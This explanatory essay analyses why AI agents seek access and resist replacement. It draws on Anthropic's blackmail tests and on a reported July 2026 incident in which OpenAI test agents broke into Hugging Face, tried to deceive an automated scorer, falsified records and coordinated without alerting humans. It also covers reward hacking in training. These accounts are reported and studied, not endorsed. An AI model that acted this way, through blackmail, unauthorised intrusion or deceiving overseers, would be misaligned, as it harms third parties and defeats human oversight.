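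*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of wording, reproduces passages from Anthropic's account of its tests on language models. According to these passages, models from every major developer that Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to do harm, such as blackmail or corporate espionage, when they had enough freedom and something blocked their goals. Anthropic attributed this to deliberate reasoning rather than confusion, and said it knew of no such case in real use at the time.

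The version that best tests motive removed the conflict over goals. The model had no explicit goal, and the company told it that its replacement had exactly the same priorities and would perform better. Most models still resorted to blackmail. A model that cared only about the company's aims and believed this message would have had no instrumental reason to resist replacement, because the new system would serve those aims at least as well.

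Some models reasoned that nobody could verify the claim about the replacement's priorities, and others distrusted Kyle because of the affair. For these models, avoiding replacement could still be a means to the company's aims. Suppose, as an invented example, that those aims are worth 1 if someone pursues them well and 0 otherwise, that the old model would certainly do so, and that it thinks there is a 20% chance that the new one won't. Avoiding replacement is then worth 0.2 to the old model, before counting the harm that blackmail does. Other models mostly reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Some simply declared that self-preservation was critical, or invented a rule that permitted it.

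Anthropic suspected that the blackmail came from a mixture of a desire to survive, poor reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up. Imitation of stories is also hard to rule out, since a secret affair and an imminent replacement make blackmail an obvious next plot event. A better test would give the model a way to check the replacement's priorities. If blackmail then became rare, distrust of the replacement would explain most of it. If blackmail stayed common, a desire to survive for its own sake, imitation and habit would become more likely explanations.

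In a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026) in April, models also acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that other models were present in the scenario. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying the way humans protect people they care about, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. An instrumental explanation would require the other model's survival to help with the task. An experimenter could test this by having the other model do part of the work in some runs and nothing useful in others.

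### Agents in ordinary training and use

In a contrived scenario, a model may be playing along. Observations from training and use partly avoid this problem, but nobody chooses the conditions in advance. ROME's developers reported that during reinforcement learning, the language-model agent opened an unauthorised network connection and mined cryptocurrency without being prompted to do either. They described these events as instrumental side effects of learning to use tools. Money and computing power would help with many goals, but the mining was instrumental only if the agent expected it to serve another goal, and the events alone don't establish that.

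Evidence of agents seeking power over long periods appears to be scarcer. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) summarises a risk review from May by the evaluation organisation METR. According to this secondhand summary, no company had found clear evidence of long-term power-seeking in its deployed systems, but at least 16% of agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. An agent can seek access or information to get through its current task without any plan beyond it.

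### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the tests. It called their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company let two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, study the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days.

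METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's team worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

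The tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness gives no way to reach the flag. The agents soon worked out the flags by a method the instructions prohibited, but they thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag this way. They therefore looked for a way to deceive the scorer, which required finding out how it worked.

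The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI did not run such a check on the transcripts, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag it already had. The agents' behavior fits an instrumental motive well, because they pursued something that would have been useful only if their mistaken belief had been true, like the shopper who drives to an empty shop.

Early reports gave a slightly different account of the agents' motive. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark, and OpenAI's technical report in August described agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions. METR judged that learning about the scorer was the more important motive. Many agents were already confident that their task had no solution, so they would have had little reason to search for one.

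METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour on July 11. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
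| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

In about 60% of cases, the main motive was to understand or gain access to the scorer, and in about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully and warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might want records of earlier attempts to learn how the scorer had judged them.

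Agents mostly sought credentials and access as steps towards information. The search for Hugging Face logins began when an agent noticed a restricted dataset that might hold something useful. The logins were a means of reaching the datasets, and the datasets were a means of getting a passing score. But agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help. Many joined hoping to find something interesting to share, and the 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials had reason to want them for more than one purpose.

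The agents also tried to hide what they had done. At least 20% of those whose transcripts METR examined showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of the record, apparently as tests. They said they did this to satisfy the automated scorer, and they rarely wrote about deceiving people. Hiding evidence was useful only because they expected the scorer to look for it.

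### Changes in what was useful

Nobody ran the incident as an experiment, but conditions varied within it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22%. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from this group. If the chance of coming up had been the same for every task, the share would have been about 22%. Instead, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

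(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This pattern is expected if the motive is instrumental, because an agent that can complete its task in the intended way has less use for outside help. But agents stuck on impossible tasks also worked for longer, which gave them more time to come across the board. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to take part. To separate the effect of usefulness from that of opportunity, an analyst would have to compare agents that searched for equally long on solvable and impossible tasks.

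Earlier episodes at OpenAI also occurred when agents' tasks were blocked. On May 8, an agent working on a spreadsheet couldn't open links to files it needed, so it tried to gain internet access. Four days later, another agent couldn't reach a protein database and left a note asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. OpenAI reports that its models probed their surroundings most often when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken.

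Some agents changed course when a means no longer looked useful. One agent that coordinated much of the work sent others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs the agents had to attack. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so METR couldn't rule out that it had simply run out of time.

Another agent had prepared a way to learn about the scorer while submitting its work. Before trying it, the agent estimated that the flag it already had was more than 90% likely to pass. The plan would help only if the flag failed, which it put at under 5%, and might have a 20% chance of ruining its result. The agent deleted the plan. These rough estimates don't quite fit together, but the agent was weighing the value of information against the risk of getting it, as the shopper would before making a phone call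 that might lose her the last bar.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

Agents that had already seen their flag by the forbidden route called themselves "poisoned," because they expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did next. Many kept working anyway, though they would have had no reason to if they had cared only about their own scores and had seen no way to repair them. Some took part in experiments that gave the other agents information about the scorer but could end their own runs, and some lost their runs as a result.

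Recruiters on the board looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent with a very large allowance left worried about losing its chance, then concluded that its own prospects might already be close to zero and that sacrificing itself was rational. Others described setting up such experiments as altruistic, because they expected to be gone before any results arrived. METR didn't notice agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing.

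Survival was not an overriding goal for these agents. For example, when a new agent arrived with the same task and far more time to work on it, the agent that had started the message board passed on its notes so that the newcomer could take over the research. This fits Bostrom's point that a program with many copies may not need to protect each one.

That explanation fits agents that share a task better than it fits an agent that helps others whose success would not raise its own score. Such an agent may have cared about its peers' success or taken their requests as instructions, a possibility that METR raises. It may also have been following a habit. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to each other through an official tool, and its investigation found that agents had also learned to use improvised channels during training. In one training run behind the main model, the overall rate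 of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious communication, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply.

### Habits that training rewarded

OpenAI also found direct evidence that training had reinforced the search for access. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent explored the machine it was running on, found that it had far more control than intended, used this to change the time, and was rewarded. In another task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library was rewarded after finding the original and copying it. This kind of probing became more common over the part of training that OpenAI examined.

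*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes controlled experiments that trained language models by reinforcement learning in four games. Each game had a loophole, such as a flawed measure of success or a chance to tamper with the reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

Past reward for seeking access doesn't rule out an instrumental motive. Training could have taught the models that access often helps with a blocked task, or it could have taught them to seek access whenever they can get it. A model that learned the first should stop seeking access when it can't help, while a model that learned the second should continue, like the maze-walking agent that kept collecting keys after it had enough to open every chest.

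The agents' written reasoning suggests that many knew why they wanted access and knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, but more often the agents continued. One justified this by noting that the task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human or reporting the behaviour elsewhere, and none did so.

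Such reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not reveal everything that caused the behaviour, because an agent can give a sensible reason for something it would have done anyway. METR's team also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, which were too long for people to read in the time available. The model sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing, and METR worried that its accounts might be too charitable.

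### Missing comparisons

The incident included no runs in which the same agents had the same opportunity but no use for it. Such runs would need only small changes. The experimenters could tell some agents that nobody would inspect their transcripts and that the flags they already had would therefore be enough. If those agents still tried to learn about the scorer as often as before, their belief about the check couldn't explain the behaviour. Another group could have the opportunity to break into a private dataset unrelated to the scorer or the tasks. An agent that learned the dataset was unrelated and broke in anyway would more likely be acting from habit, or valuing access for its own sake.

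METR couldn't try this on the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR has called for future investigations to cover both, though it accepts that a full one could take weeks or months.

OpenAI later built a new test of how often models compromise systems outside their task. It gave some models the instructions and surrounding software that customers use, instead of the lighter instructions from its research tests. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. As in DeepMind's shutdown tests, a model's working conditions can make a very large difference. But OpenAI changed the agents' rules, not how useful outside access was to them, so the drop shows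 that agents respond to such rules but doesn't explain why they sought access in the first place.

The July figures also come from an unusual group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR examined those that had found the message board. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board when the attack began and had been for at least four hours, more than 90% soon joined the attack. We can't infer from that rate what the other agents would have done, since many of them may have had a solvable task, a smaller allowance for reasoning, or no contact with peers who were already attacking.
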